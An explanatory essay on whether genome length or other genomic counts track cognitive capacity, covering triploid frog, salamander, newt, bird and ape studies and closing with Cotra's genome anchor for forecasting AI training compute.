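The best test so far, reported in *Ploidy and neuron size impact nervous system development and function in Xenopus* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2026), used the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. A frog's egg normally discards a spare set of chromosomes soon after fertilisation. The researchers prevented this in half of each clutch by putting the eggs in an ice bath for 15 minutes. The resulting embryos were triploid, with two sets of chromosomes from the mother and one from the father, so their cells had 1.5 times as much DNA as those of their diploid siblings. They developed at about the same rate as the diploids and grew into normal-looking frogs.

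The nuclei of the triploid neurons had 1.5 times the normal volume. To measure whole neurons, the researchers made a few cells in each brain produce a fluorescent protein, then reconstructed those cells in three dimensions. Their main comparison used 26 diploid and 17 triploid neurons from the forebrain. The triploid cell bodies had about 1.5 times the normal volume, and so did the neurites, the long branches that carry signals to and from the cell body. The triploid neurites were nearly twice as long in total and reached further from the cell body, but they had about the same number of branches and endings.

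The neurites could double in length with only 1.5 times the volume because they were slightly thinner. A thin tube of length l and diameter d has

volume = πd²l/4 and surface area = πdl

Liu and colleagues found that the surface area of the neurites rose 1.71-fold. Since their volume rose 1.5-fold, their typical diameter was 1.5/1.71, or 0.88, of the normal one. Their length must have risen by 1.5/0.88², or about 1.9 times, which agrees with the measured lengths. The fall in average diameter was not statistically significant by itself, but thin stretches made up a significantly larger share of the triploid neurites' length. When a sphere's volume rises 1.5-fold, its surface area rises only 1.31-fold, so the cell bodies gained less surface than volume. For the whole neuron, surface area rose 1.65-fold. Surface area matters because the surface membrane contains the channels that produce electrical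 signals and the synapses that connect neurons.

Triploid brains had about a third fewer cells than diploid ones, both when the researchers counted nuclei in images of eight brains of each kind and when they broke up whole brains and ran the cells through a flow cytometer. The difference appeared in several brain regions and at several stages of development. It almost offset the larger size of the neurons, so the triploid brains were only slightly larger than normal and had nearly the same shape. The formula predicts this reduction in cells, since a brain of the same size with 1.5 times as much DNA per cell should have 67 percent as many neurons.

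Cells in triploid brains did not die more often, so the shortage of cells came from slower production. At one stage, the triploid brains had fewer than half as many dividing cells. However, an average shortfall of only about 0.6 rounds of division is enough to leave a brain with a third fewer cells.

If the sampled neurons are typical, a triploid brain has nearly 1.3 times as much total neurite length as a diploid brain, because it has two-thirds as many neurons but each has 1.9 times the neurite length. It would still have only about two-thirds as many branch endings. Liu and colleagues didn't count synapses, so it isn't clear whether the triploid brain has more connections or fewer. The sample also leaves out the largest neurons, whose neurites extend too far for the microscope to follow.

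### How the triploid tadpoles behaved

In freely swimming tadpoles, the forebrain, midbrain and hindbrain were all more active in triploids than in diploids. The researchers measured activity in 27 diploid and 26 triploid brains from six clutches, using a chemical change in the protein ERK that follows the firing of neurons. The method gives a single snapshot of each brain after death, so it can't show how individual neurons fire.

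The researchers put six tadpoles of each kind in neighbouring dishes, shook the dishes briefly and filmed the tadpoles for two minutes. The triploids swam faster than their diploid siblings in the first second after the vibration but slower during the last minute. On days five to seven after fertilisation, fewer triploids than diploids kept swimming for the whole recording. Vibration clearly raised brain activity in diploids, but the small rise in triploids was not statistically significant.

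The researchers think that weaker inhibition in the brain may have caused the triploids' faster startle, which also shows that their muscles could work hard for a moment. Their slower cruising is harder to attribute to the brain, because every tissue in a triploid has larger cells, and Cadart and colleagues found in 2023 that extra sets of chromosomes lower the metabolic rate of *Xenopus*. A tadpole that uses energy more slowly might cruise more slowly even if its brain were normal.

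Liu and colleagues also tested whether diploid and triploid tadpoles differ in learning. They repeated the vibration seven times in a session, with a three-minute rest after each recording, and compared startle and cruising speeds across the repetitions. Neither group changed its speed. This is weak evidence that the two groups learn equally well, because the test can't detect poorer learning in triploids when normal diploids show no sign of learning.

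### Why siblings make a better comparison

Comparing siblings separates the effects of the amount of DNA from those of its sequence far better than comparing species does. A salamander and a frog differ in genome length, but also in thousands of genes, body size and diet, and they have evolved separately for hundreds of millions of years. Any of these could explain a difference between their brains. The triploid tadpoles had the same parents as the diploids, grew up under the same conditions and had no genes that a diploid sibling could not also have inherited. Their extra DNA also appeared in one generation, so natural selection had no time to adjust the brain to its larger cells.

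Unlike the repetitive DNA that lengthened salamander genomes, the third set of chromosomes adds working genes as well as junk, and extra copies of genes could change how much of each protein a cell makes. Liu and colleagues checked for this by sequencing RNA from the brains. The relative activity of different genes was very similar in the two groups, so an imbalance between genes probably did not cause the differences. A more direct test would add several billion base pairs of non-coding DNA and no genes, which nobody has done in an animal.

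The cold shock is another possible problem, since the diploid siblings did not go through it. It happened before the first cell division, days before the brain formed, and the extra DNA explains the size of the changes well. But a control group of chilled embryos that stayed diploid could have ruled out an effect of the cold on behaviour.

This result bears on whether DNA can be counted as instructions. A triploid tadpole has 50 percent more DNA per cell than a diploid one, but it has almost no new information and a third fewer brain cells.

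### Simplified brains in salamanders

Salamanders have had much longer genomes than most vertebrates for over a hundred million years, and their brains are unusually simple. In *Paedomorphosis and simplification in the nervous system of salamanders*, Roth, Nishikawa and colleagues (1993) compared 23 features of the brain and senses across the main groups of vertebrates, from hagfishes to mammals. For each feature, they looked for the history on the family tree that needed the fewest evolutionary changes. If sharks, bony fishes and frogs all have the complex form of a feature and salamanders have a simple one, a single loss in salamanders is more likely than a separate gain in each of the others.

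By this method, salamanders had lost complexity in 19 of the 23 features. Two others could equally well have become simpler or always been simple, and one seems to have been simple since the earliest vertebrates. The remaining feature, a direct connection from each eye to the same side of the midbrain, is more developed in one group of salamanders than in vertebrates generally. The researchers found that some parts of the salamander brain are simpler than the same parts in lampreys and hagfishes, whose lineages separated from ours before jaws evolved.

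In *Genome size, secondary simplification, and the evolution of the brain in salamanders* (1997), Roth, Nishikawa and Wake proposed that growth of the genome caused this simplification. Larger cells divide, move and specialise more slowly, so an animal may become an adult before its brain has finished developing, a form of paedomorphosis (the retention of juvenile features in adults). The optic tectum, the main visual centre of the midbrain, is an example. Its neurons form next to the fluid-filled cavity inside the brain, and in many vertebrates they then migrate outwards into several layers. In salamanders most of them stay near the cavity, so the tectum consists mainly of one layer of cell bodies with a layer of fibres outside it.

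More precise evidence comes from seven species of lungless salamander. In *Miniaturization in plethodontid salamanders*, Roth, Rottluff and colleagues (1990) used six brains from each species to measure cell size and estimate the number of neurons in the parts of the brain that contain the main visual centres. They measured brain volume in five animals from each species. The last column of the table applies the formula above, starting from the dusky salamander and assuming that these regions take up a constant share of the brain.

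| Salamander | Genome length (Gb) | Neuron diameter (thousandths of a millimetre) | Brain volume (mm³) | Neurons in visual regions | Predicted neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain dusky | 14 | 8.9 | 2.1 | 144,000 | – |
| Two-lined | 20 | 9.1 | 3.3 | 131,000 | 158,000 |
| Red-backed | 22 | 9.5 | 3.6 | 130,000 | 158,000 |
| Mexican pygmy (*Thorius*) | 25 | 11.8 | 1.4 | 58,000 | 55,000 |
| California slender | 36 | 12.5 | 2.3 | 90,000 | 61,000 |
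| Costa Rican (*Bolitoglossa*) | 67 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 136,000 | 102,000 |
| Italian cave | 75 | 16.5 | 12.1 | 187,000 | 158,000 |

Neuron volume rises about sixfold across the table and genome length about fivefold. The Costa Rican salamander has a brain more than three times as large as the dusky salamander's but slightly fewer neurons in its visual regions. The formula uses only brain volume and DNA, yet it is correct to within about a third for five of the six species.

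Genome length alone would be a poor guide to these neuron counts. The Italian cave salamander has the longest genome, but it also has the most neurons because its brain is by far the largest. The four species with the largest neurons all belong to one branch of the family tree, so the table contains fewer than seven independent pieces of evidence.

The species that do better than the formula predicts have features that make up for their large cells. Cell bodies fill about 29 percent of the midbrain's grey matter in the Italian cave salamander, but only 16 percent in the two-lined salamander. *Thorius*, which has a tiny head as well as fairly large cells, has smaller fluid-filled spaces than most of the other species and devotes more of its brain to vision. Its head is one twenty-seventh the volume of the Italian cave salamander's, yet it has almost a third as many neurons in these regions.

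These adjustments seem to work. All seven species have very few neurons for vision, with 35,000 to 87,000 in the optic tectum compared with roughly 800,000 in the edible frog. Even so, small lungless salamanders can spot prey the size of a fruit fly from up to 50 centimetres away, and some catch flying insects with their tongues. A simpler brain with fewer neurons can be very good at the task an animal most depends on, although catching insects is weak evidence of an ability to solve new problems.

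### Frogs and the direction of cause

Frogs have shorter genomes than salamanders but show a similar pattern. In 1994 Roth, Blanke and Wake found that brains were simpler in frogs and salamanders with larger cells. Longer genomes may also have contributed to the loss of the middle ear in some frogs, because the middle ear forms late in development.

Frogs whose chromosome sets doubled naturally give a closer comparison. Two species of grey treefrog in North America look alike, but one has two sets of chromosomes in each cell and the other has four. Gerhardt, Walkowiak and colleagues (2021), in *Anuran Vocal Communication*, found that the species with four sets has fewer brain neurons and larger spinal motor neurons. In triploids of the two-set species, larger cells went with changes in the timing of mating calls and in the timing the frogs preferred to hear. The frogs showed no obvious loss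 of ability, which fits the *Xenopus* result, where the triploids swam differently but did not do everything worse.

The comparisons between species can't show which change came first. A salamander lineage that already developed slowly might have tolerated a long genome better, so simple brains could have come before the extra DNA or along with it. The *Xenopus* experiment makes it more likely that extra DNA was at least part of the cause, because adding DNA changed the size and number of neurons within one generation. But the triploids' brains were not simpler in shape. A 50 percent increase in DNA may be too small to simplify a brain's shape, since some salamanders have several times as much DNA as other salamanders and far more than any frog. The experiment therefore supports the link from DNA to cell number better than the link from cell number to simpler anatomy.

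### Newts in mazes

Two studies from the 1950s tested learning more directly. Gerhard Fankhauser and colleagues in 1955, and Vernon and Butsch in 1957, trained newts with three or four sets of chromosomes to find their way through a maze. According to Williams and Herrup's summary of the results, the newts' brains had the normal mass but contained larger neurons, and only 50 to 70 percent of the normal number. The formula predicts 67 percent for three sets and 50 percent for four. Williams and Herrup also report that these newts moved about as well as normal ones but took two to three times as many trials to learn the maze.

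This is the strongest evidence that extra DNA can reduce cognitive capacity, since it combines an experimental change in DNA with a test of learning. The difference is large, but Williams and Herrup report it without sample sizes or a measure of the variation between animals, so its precision is hard to judge. Larger cells also affect the whole body. A newt with fewer cells in its eyes might see the maze less clearly, and one with a lower metabolic rate might be less motivated to reach the end. The newts' normal movement makes a muscle problem less likely but doesn't rule out poorer eyesight or lower motivation.

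Denton and colleagues reported in 2017 that some mole salamanders with extra chromosome sets walked a shorter distance on a treadmill than diploids. The salamanders with extra sets belong to a separate all-female lineage, so their genes differ too. Still, this result and the slow-cruising tadpoles give some reason to suspect that stamina or metabolism could affect performance in a maze. Researchers could repeat the newt experiment with modern methods to test vision, motivation and learning separately.

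Neuron number is only loosely related to learning. Williams and Herrup describe experiments in which young frogs and rats given excess growth hormone developed 20 to 60 percent more neurons. In several of these experiments, the animals also got better at learning to avoid something unpleasant, but growth hormone has many other effects on the body. Some people of normal intelligence have brains of only half the average weight, with no sign that their neurons are packed more densely. Healthy adults can differ twofold in the number of neurons in the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Losing a third of the neurons in a small brain may well matter, but these results are not enough to predict how much.

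### Parrots and other birds

Birds are the other group in which species with longer genomes seem to have smaller brains for their body size. Andrews and Gregory reported this pattern in parrots and cockatoos in 2009. Liu and colleagues cite that study and later work by Gregory as evidence that relative brain size falls in birds as genomes and cells get larger.

The pattern looks like the one in salamanders, but it doesn't follow from the tadpole experiment, where extra DNA gave the triploid tadpoles fewer neurons but slightly larger brains. Some other step must connect a long genome to a small brain in birds, and flight and metabolism are the obvious candidates. Bird genomes range from about 0.9 Gb in some hummingbirds, which burn energy extremely fast, to about 2.1 Gb in the ostrich, which can't fly. Parrots differ less from one another, but they also vary in body mass and in how they fly.

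In *Genome size versus geographic range size in birds*, Grzywacz and Skórka (2021) found that birds with longer genomes also tend to live across larger areas, after allowing for body mass, relative brain mass and shared ancestry. Relative brain mass had no effect on range, although they had expected larger ranges to favour cognitive ability because widespread species face more varied conditions. Because so many bird traits vary together with genome length, a correlation with any one of them is weak evidence of a direct effect.

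Even a direct effect would be small compared with the tenfold difference in neuron number between ravens and chickens. By the formula, a parrot with a genome 20 percent longer than another's and a brain of the same size would have about 17 percent fewer neurons.

### Where length may count against cognition

Among mammals the effect is usually small. By the formula, a human brain has at most about 10 percent fewer neurons than it would with a mouse-length genome, which is tiny compared with the actual difference in neuron number between the two species. Mammals with larger brains also tend to have larger neurons on average, without having longer genomes.

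Larger neurons can be an advantage. Their extra membrane has room for more channels and synapses, which can make signals less noisy and better timed. Longer neurites can reach more distant cells, and thicker ones carry signals faster, though the triploid tadpoles' neurites were, if anything, thinner. Goriounova and colleagues found in 2018 that people with larger pyramidal neurons, a common type in the cortex, tended to have higher IQ scores. These people all had genomes of about the same length, so the result is about neuron size, not extra DNA. It does show that fewer, larger neurons are not necessarily worse. But larger neurons also need more energy and material, which limits their benefit.

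Evolution can also make up for large cells by enlarging the brain. *Xenopus laevis* has a longer genome, larger cells and a larger brain than its relative *Xenopus tropicalis*. When Liu and colleagues made triploids of either species, the brain hardly grew. This suggests that a larger brain can evolve over many generations even though a sudden increase in DNA hardly enlarges it. The Italian cave salamander may also have kept its neuron count high by evolving a larger brain.

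Genome length is therefore most likely to limit cognition in animals with very long genomes and little room for a larger brain. The Neuse River waterdog, with a genome of 118 Gb, would need a brain about six times as large as the Iberian ribbed newt's to hold the same number of neurons, if neuron size is proportional to genome size. Small lungless salamanders have even less room, because their heads are only a few millimetres across. In such groups a longer genome probably reduces the number of neurons an animal can have, and may reduce what it can learn. Lungfishes may be similarly limited, but the effect cannot be estimated without neuron counts or learning tests.

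## Whether any other genomic count follows cognitive capacity

No other genomic count that biologists have proposed reliably predicts cognitive capacity. Gene number does little better than genome length, and the share of non-coding DNA mostly reflects genome length. Counts based on how cells process and regulate RNA look more promising, but much of their correlation with cognitive capacity comes from the difference between vertebrates and simpler organisms. Research on humans and other apes suggests that a good count may not exist, because changing a few bases can alter how many neurons a brain grows.

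Many of these studies use the number of cell types in the body as a measure of complexity and don't measure cognition. This gives a new kind of gut cell as much weight as a new kind of neuron, so a genomic count could closely follow the number of cell types and still be a poor guide to what an animal can learn.

### Protein-coding genes

In the 1990s, some estimates of the number of human genes reached 140,000. The draft genome of 2001 suggested about 31,000, and the figure has since fallen to about 20,000. The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, has 19,700 genes, according to *The Primary Role of Noncoding RNA in the Pathogenesis of Cancer*. A fruit fly has a much larger brain than the worm but only about 14,000 genes. *Alternative Splicing as a Modulator of the Interferon-Gamma Pathway* gives about 40,000 for rice.

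Hahn and Wray (2002) named this mismatch in *The g-value paradox*. The G-value is the number of genes in one set of chromosomes, and biologists had assumed that it would follow complexity once they set non-coding DNA aside. Hahn and Wray guessed that some "lowly organism", probably a plant, would soon turn out to have more genes than humans, and rice did.

Salamanders don't have unusual numbers of genes either. Smith, Putta and colleagues (2009), in *Genic regions of a large salamander genome contain long introns*, compared 577 axolotl genes with human ones and found that 498 matched one-to-one. From the rest, they estimated that the axolotl has about 2 percent more duplicated genes than humans. This was only a sample, but it agrees with the full counts for lungfishes, which are also close to the human number.

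Hahn and Wray thought the paradox might disappear if biologists could measure an "I-value", the total information that a genome encodes. One reason for hope was that genes work in combination, and the number of combinations grows faster than the number of genes. With n genes there are

n(n − 1)/2

possible pairs. Hahn and Wray calculated 480 million pairs for humans and 162 million for the worm. With today's gene counts, the figures are 200 million and 194 million, and rice has 800 million. Counting larger groups of genes would not help, because any formula that depends only on gene number and rises with it must rank species in the same order as gene number does.

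They also doubted that even a perfect I-value would predict complexity, since organisms can need different numbers of instructions for the same result. Some bacteria, for example, use three enzymes to make the amino acid proline, while fungi and plants use two and bacteria of the group *Clostridia* use one.

Total protein length is a slightly better measure than gene number. *The relationship between proteome size, structural disorder and organism complexity* added up the amino acids in the longest protein from each gene. In species other than plants, the number of cell types rose roughly with the fourth power of this total. By that rule, a species with 10 percent more protein sequence should have 46 percent more cell types, so a small error in the total would cause a large error in the prediction.

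### The share of non-coding DNA

Humans do rank highest in one comparison, the share of DNA that doesn't code for protein. Taft and Mattick calculated this share for 85 species in *Increasing biological complexity is positively correlated with the relative genome-wide expansion*. It was 5 to 24 percent in bacteria and other cells without a nucleus, 26 to 52 percent in single-celled organisms with a nucleus, 71 to 80 percent in plants, 74 to 93 percent in invertebrates and 89 to 98 percent in vertebrates. *The relationship between non-protein-coding DNA and eukaryotic complexity* (Taft, Pheasant and Mattick, 2007) again reported that the share rises consistently with complexity. In *Video Q&A*, Mattick calls the extent of non-coding DNA the only thing that scales with complexity.

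A little algebra shows why this measure can't rank vertebrates. If a genome has length G and contains c base pairs of coding DNA, the non-coding share is

1 − c/G

Vertebrates have similar amounts of coding DNA, so their non-coding share depends almost entirely on genome size, G. About 1.2 percent of human DNA, or 36 Mb, codes for protein. The table shows what the non-coding share would be if every species had 36 Mb of coding DNA.

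| Species | Genome length (Gb) | Non-coding share (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Pufferfish | 0.4 | 91 |
| Raven | 1.2 | 97.0 |
| Mouse | 2.7 | 98.7 |
| Human | 3 | 98.8 |
| Axolotl | 32 | 99.89 |
| Marbled lungfish | 130 | 99.97 |

The order is the same as for genome length, with the raven below the mouse and the lungfish at the top. Humans ranked first in Taft and Mattick's data because the only vertebrates they included were a pufferfish, a mouse and a human. Science 2.0's *is most of the human genome functional* calls Mattick's data "extremely selective". Even among the 85 species, a mosquito scored higher than the pufferfish. Taft and Mattick attribute this to differences in the amount of repetitive DNA.

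Defenders of the measure treat salamanders as an exception. The Finch and Pea's *Having your cake and eating it* (2013) quotes a passage that attributes unusually large genomes to extra chromosome sets or transposable elements, not to more genetic complexity. Extra chromosome sets would not change the non-coding share, since they increase coding and non-coding DNA in the same proportion. Transposable elements lengthened salamander genomes, but they also make up at least half of the human genome. Excluding them for salamanders while counting them for humans would guarantee the desired result. To compare the two fairly, a researcher would have to know which of the elements are functional, and that can't be determined from the non-coding share.

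The comparison also treats related species as independent evidence. Of the 85 species, 67 were bacteria or archaea, and the clearest jumps in the non-coding share came with the cell nucleus and with multicellular bodies, changes that happened only a few times in evolution. *ncDNA and drift drive binding site accumulation* (Ruths and Nakhleh, 2012) found that species with more non-coding DNA also had more complex gene regulation, but it covered only five species. Its simulations produced a similar pattern without selection for complexity, because extra DNA gives proteins more places to attach by chance.

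### Alternative splicing

A cell can make more than one protein from a gene through alternative splicing. After cutting the introns out of the RNA copy, the cell joins the remaining pieces, called exons, and sometimes leaves one out. If a gene has ten exons and the cell can keep or skip each of the middle eight, it could make 256 different messenger RNAs.

Cells make far fewer RNA messages than the possible combinations of exons would allow. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond gene length*, found that in humans, mice, zebrafish and thale cress, the number of known messages per gene rises much more slowly than the number of possible combinations. Across 2,683 genomes, the average number of exons per gene levels off at about ten, so it is of little use for distinguishing one vertebrate from another.

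The amount of splicing varies more. In *Correcting for Differential Transcript Coverage Reveals a Strong Relationship between Alternative Splicing*, Chen, Bush and colleagues (2014) measured it in 47 species of animals, plants, fungi and single-celled organisms. Biologists have sequenced far more RNA from humans than from most species, which makes human splicing look more extensive than it is. Chen and colleagues therefore drew ten RNA fragments at random for each gene, counted the splicing events, and averaged the counts over 100 draws. For 24 species, they could compare splicing with other genomic measures. The table shows how much of the variation in the number of cell types each measure accounted for, before and after correction for shared ancestry.

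| Measure | Before correction (percent) | After correction (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Splicing events per gene | 87 | 87 |
| Share of genes with alternative splicing | 80 | 77 |
| Protein-binding regions per protein | 59 | 59 |
| Total protein length | 31 | 49 |
| Number of genes | about 0 | 26 |

Splicing is the best measure in this table. But cells also splice RNA by mistake, and complex animals may simply make more of these mistakes, because selection tends to be weaker in their smaller effective populations.

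Bénitière, Necsulea and Duret (2024), in *Random genetic drift sets an upper limit on mRNA splicing accuracy*, compared alternative splicing in 53 species of insects and vertebrates. It was more common in species that live longer, have larger bodies or show other signs of small populations. The rate was 3.4 percent in humans and 3.8 percent in a leafcutter bee, the highest of the 53 species.

They also looked for signs that the variants were useful. Cells translate RNA three letters at a time, so adding or removing a number of letters that isn't a multiple of three garbles the rest of the protein. Random errors would change the length by a multiple of three about a third of the time. The rarest variants did so in 30 to 40 percent of cases, close to the rate for random errors, and the most common variants in up to 60 or 70 percent. The common variants, which are more likely to be functional,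 tended to occur at lower rates in the more complex species, but they should occur at higher rates if useful splicing made animals complex.

*Transcript diversity reflects deleterious RNA processing errors shaped by population size* (2026) further supports the error explanation. Mi, Guan and colleagues compared the same tissues across 75 animal species and found less variety in RNA messages in species with larger effective populations. Among the 12 species with a known number of cell types, the link between splicing and cell types was no longer significant once they allowed for both population size and ancestry, though 12 species are too few to rule out a real link.

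de la Fuente, Díaz-Villanueva and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative splicing across the tree of life*, disagree that splicing is mainly error. They calculated how many recorded messages each letter of coding DNA appears in, on average, for 1,494 species. After they adjusted for how thoroughly biologists had studied each species, the averages were 2.8 for mammals, 2.5 for birds, 2.3 for arthropods (insects and their relatives), 2.1 for plants and 2.0 for fish. In mammals and birds, splicing rose as coding DNA took up a smaller share of each gene. They argue that such a close link with gene structure points to regulation, not accident. But longer introns may also give cells more chances to make mistakes, so the link fits both explanations.

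Whoever is right about errors, these averages don't follow cognition well. Mammals and birds have the highest averages, but insects rank above fish, and so do plants, which have no neurons. Octopuses are another exception. In *MicroRNAs are deeply linked to the emergence of the complex octopus brain*, Zolotarov, Fromm and colleagues (2022) studied RNA from 18 octopus tissues and found that alternative splicing was typical for an invertebrate.

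### MicroRNA families

MicroRNAs are RNA molecules about 22 letters long that attach to matching messenger RNAs and reduce how much protein the cell makes from them. Biologists group microRNA genes with a common origin into families. Zolotarov and colleagues found 164 microRNA genes in the common octopus, belonging to 138 families. The octopus has more families than chickens (107), clawed frogs (106) or zebrafish (100).

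Ninety of these microRNA families arose after the octopus's ancestors separated from those of oysters. One genus of oysters gained only five in the same time. Octopuses and squid share 43 of the new families, none of which are found in their relative the nautilus, which has a simpler nervous system. Of these 43, 34 are most active in nervous tissue. The binding sites of the new microRNAs have also changed less between two octopus species than comparable sequences have, which suggests that the sites are useful.

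Vertebrates gained many microRNAs too. *The Vertebrate Genomes Project Phase I* traced 404 families across 553 genomes and found 93 new ones in the ancestor of placental mammals, 31 in the ancestor of monkeys and apes, and 21 in the ancestor of apes and Old World monkeys. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved large brains separately, so gains in both are better evidence of a link between microRNAs and cognitive capacity than a correlation among close relatives would be.

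Within vertebrates, however, the number of microRNA families follows cognitive capacity poorly. A frog has almost as many families as a chicken. *Reference genomes and fossils revise bat family phylogeny and biogeography* reports 188 families across 103 bat species, well above the octopus's total. *First insights into the miRNA landscape of Tursiops truncatus milk* lists 189 families that biologists expect to find across placental mammals, a group that includes both mice and dolphins. Dolphins have some of the largest brains of any animal, yet they seem to have lost ten families, nine of which are missing in all whales and dolphins.

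The ranking also depends on whether researchers count microRNA families or individual microRNA genes. *The chromosome-level genome assembly of the slug Deroceras laeve* reports 178 microRNA genes in the slug, more than in the octopus. Many are duplicates from a whole-genome duplication, and 133 of the 178 belong to 50 families.

MicroRNA number may follow the complexity of the whole body rather than of the brain alone. *Substantial Hierarchical Reductions of Genetic and Morphological Traits* reports that free-living rotifers, which are tiny water animals, had lost 10 to 14 of 44 old microRNA families. Related parasitic worms that live inside other animals had lost 37, and their bodies had become simpler in many ways besides their nervous systems.

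### Families of genes that grew

Perhaps only certain genes matter for brains, and an animal needs many copies of them. *The Cephalopod Large Brain Enigma* reports that the octopus has greatly expanded a few gene families, including the protocadherins, which help build and maintain vertebrate nervous systems and are absent in fruit flies. But the octopus also gained genes for enzymes that break down chitin, the material of crab shells, so not every expansion is obviously connected to the brain.

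In a 2025 comparison of 46 mammals, Kilili and colleagues found that species with larger brains for their body size and longer lifespans tended to have more genes in certain families. Many of those families have immune functions. The extra genes may help long-lived animals survive infection, and long-lived mammals also tend to have large brains. Choosing families after seeing the data can also produce false matches. If researchers tested 4,000 families unrelated to brain size at the usual 5 percent threshold, about 200 would appear to follow it by chance unless they corrected for the number of tests.

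A gene count also doesn't show how genes are arranged. *Emergence of novel cephalopod gene regulation and expression through large-scale genome reorganization* describes hundreds of groups of genes that are neighbours in squid and octopuses but not in other animals. Some of these groups are especially active in the nervous system. Moving a gene next to different regulatory DNA can change where in the body it is active without adding any genes or DNA.

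### Humans and chimpanzees

The measured difference between two ape genomes depends on what one counts. In 2025 Yoo and colleagues published complete genomes of six ape species besides humans. Where the human and chimpanzee sequences line up, about 1.5 percent of the letters differ. But between 12.5 and 27.3 percent of an ape genome, depending on the species compared, does not line up one to one with another ape's, mostly because stretches are repeated, added or missing.

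A few of these differences have large effects on brain growth. One is in *ARHGAP11B*, a gene that humans have and chimpanzees lack. It arose about five million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene. Later a single C changed to a G, which made cells cut 55 more letters out of the gene's RNA and gave the protein a new ending. In 2015 Florio and colleagues switched the gene on in mouse embryos. The embryos made more of the cells that produce neurons, and in some embryos the normally smooth cortex folded. A version of the gene without the one-letter change did not increase the number of neuron-producing cells.

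Other teams have since found similar effects in chimpanzee brain tissue grown from stem cells and in marmoset fetuses. Xing and colleagues reported in 2021 that adult mice with the gene had a larger cortex and more flexible memory. But the gene did not give the mice human-like cognition, and it is only one of many that differ between humans and chimpanzees.

Regulatory DNA can have similar effects. *HARE5* is a stretch of DNA about 1,200 letters long that controls a gene active in the developing brain. Its human and chimpanzee versions differ at 16 letters. Boyd and colleagues found in 2015 that mouse embryos with the human version had brains about 12 percent larger than embryos with the chimpanzee version.

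A wider search for human-specific DNA gives weaker evidence. *Identification of the shortest species-specific oligonucleotide sequences* (2025) compared 45,076 genomes and found 19,226 sequences of 16 letters that occur in the human genome and in none of the others. Together they cover at most about 0.01 percent of human DNA and tend to lie in or near genes linked to brain development and cognition. But a sequence can be unique to humans without doing anything, and being near a brain gene doesn't show that it affects the brain. The list will also shrink as biologists sequence more species.

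### Why differing bases are not bits of intelligence

It might seem possible to measure what makes humans more capable than chimpanzees by counting the bases that differ. The trouble is that most of the differences probably have no effect. In a population of N individuals, each position in the genome exists in 2N copies. If each copy mutates with probability μ per generation, there are 2Nμ new mutations at that position. A mutation with no effect on fitness has a chance of 1/2N of eventually spreading to everyone, so the rate at which such changes build up is

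2Nμ × 1/2N = μ

The rate at which neutral differences accumulate doesn't depend on population size or on the animals' abilities. These differences therefore mainly reflect how long ago two species diverged and how fast they mutate. Mice and rats differ at roughly ten times as large a share of their bases as humans and chimpanzees do, but this isn't evidence that the cognitive gap between mice and rats is ten times as wide.

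If 1.5 percent of the 3 billion letters differ at random positions between humans and chimpanzees, listing the changes takes about 0.14 bits per letter, or roughly 50 megabytes. If at most a tenth of the genome is functional, fewer than a tenth of these 45 million changes should lie in functional sequence, because selection removes many changes there. Many of those that remain affect immunity, digestion or reproduction rather than the brain.

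Equal numbers of bits also don't have equal effects. Specifying the one-letter change in *ARHGAP11B* takes about 33 bits, nearly all of them to locate it among 3 billion positions. A one-letter change that does nothing takes just as many. The *ARHGAP11B* change alters a protein in an embryo that already has the instructions for building a cortex. The 33 bits contain no plan for extra neurons, and the same change would not produce them in a roundworm.

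*The meaning of biological information* counts only the positions under selection, which removes most neutral differences and comes closer to Hahn and Wray's I-value. Biologists have reasonably precise estimates of this count for only some species, including humans and fruit flies. The count also covers the whole body, so it would not separate the instructions for a brain from those for a liver.

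## What happens when genome length is used as a parameter count

Cotra's genome anchor would have given a fairly similar answer if she had used another species' genome. An onion's genome raises the estimate about fourfold and the marbled lungfish's about 20-fold, which are small changes in a forecast whose hypotheses range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ operations. The changes are small because the estimate depends mostly on the computing power of the human brain and the length of a human generation.

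### Six guesses from biology

Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on risks from AI, wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) to estimate when someone could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning a single AI model that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did if many copies of it were in use. The report measures the computation needed for training in floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a computer performs. All its estimates of that computation assume the methods of 2020.

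Nobody knew how many operations such a model would take, so Cotra made six guesses from biology and gave each a probability.

| Hypothesis | What it takes from biology | Median training cost (operations) | Weight (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | Computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5 |
| Neural network, short horizon | Computing power of the human brain | 10³¹ | 20 |
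| Genome anchor | Computing power of the human brain, and bytes in the human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Computing power of the human brain | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30 |
| Neural network, long horizon | Computing power of the human brain | 10³⁸ | 15 |
| Evolution anchor | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10 |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

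The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched through possible genomes rather than directly through possible brains. Each genome then directed the growth of a brain, and genomes are far more compact than the brains they produce. A human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections between its neurons, while the genome takes up only 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes. If AI researchers could also search a small space of compact descriptions, their models might need far less training than if every connection had to be set separately.

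In the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), Cotra placed the genome anchor halfway between the lifetime and evolution anchors. The lifetime anchor assumes that researchers can write down the learning algorithm a baby is born with, and the evolution anchor assumes that they must repeat all the work evolution did to find it. The genome anchor assumes that they must search for the algorithm, but can do so about as efficiently as they train ordinary neural networks.

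### Two ways to read it

In one of Cotra's two interpretations of the hypothesis, researchers design a model that has only about 750 million parameters but does as much computation as a brain. That number of parameters was normal for 2020, and is half as many as the language model GPT-2 had. But each parameter would take part in about 13 million operations per second of experience, far above Cotra's range of 0.1 to 1,000 for ordinary networks.

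A model like this could work in two stages, with a small network generating a much larger one. Filan gave the example of HyperNEAT, in which a small network takes the positions of two neurons in a larger network and calculates how strongly to connect them. This lets a short description specify a very large number of connections. Filan liked the idea but thought it had not worked well. Cotra objected that "we don't make models like that" and said that attempts at similar two-stage searches had been disappointing.

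The report adds two further objections. If so few parameters could do so much, researchers would probably have exploited this already, because it would have saved them a lot of money. It also isn't clear that gradient descent, the standard method of training a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors, could find a good solution in such an unusual space.

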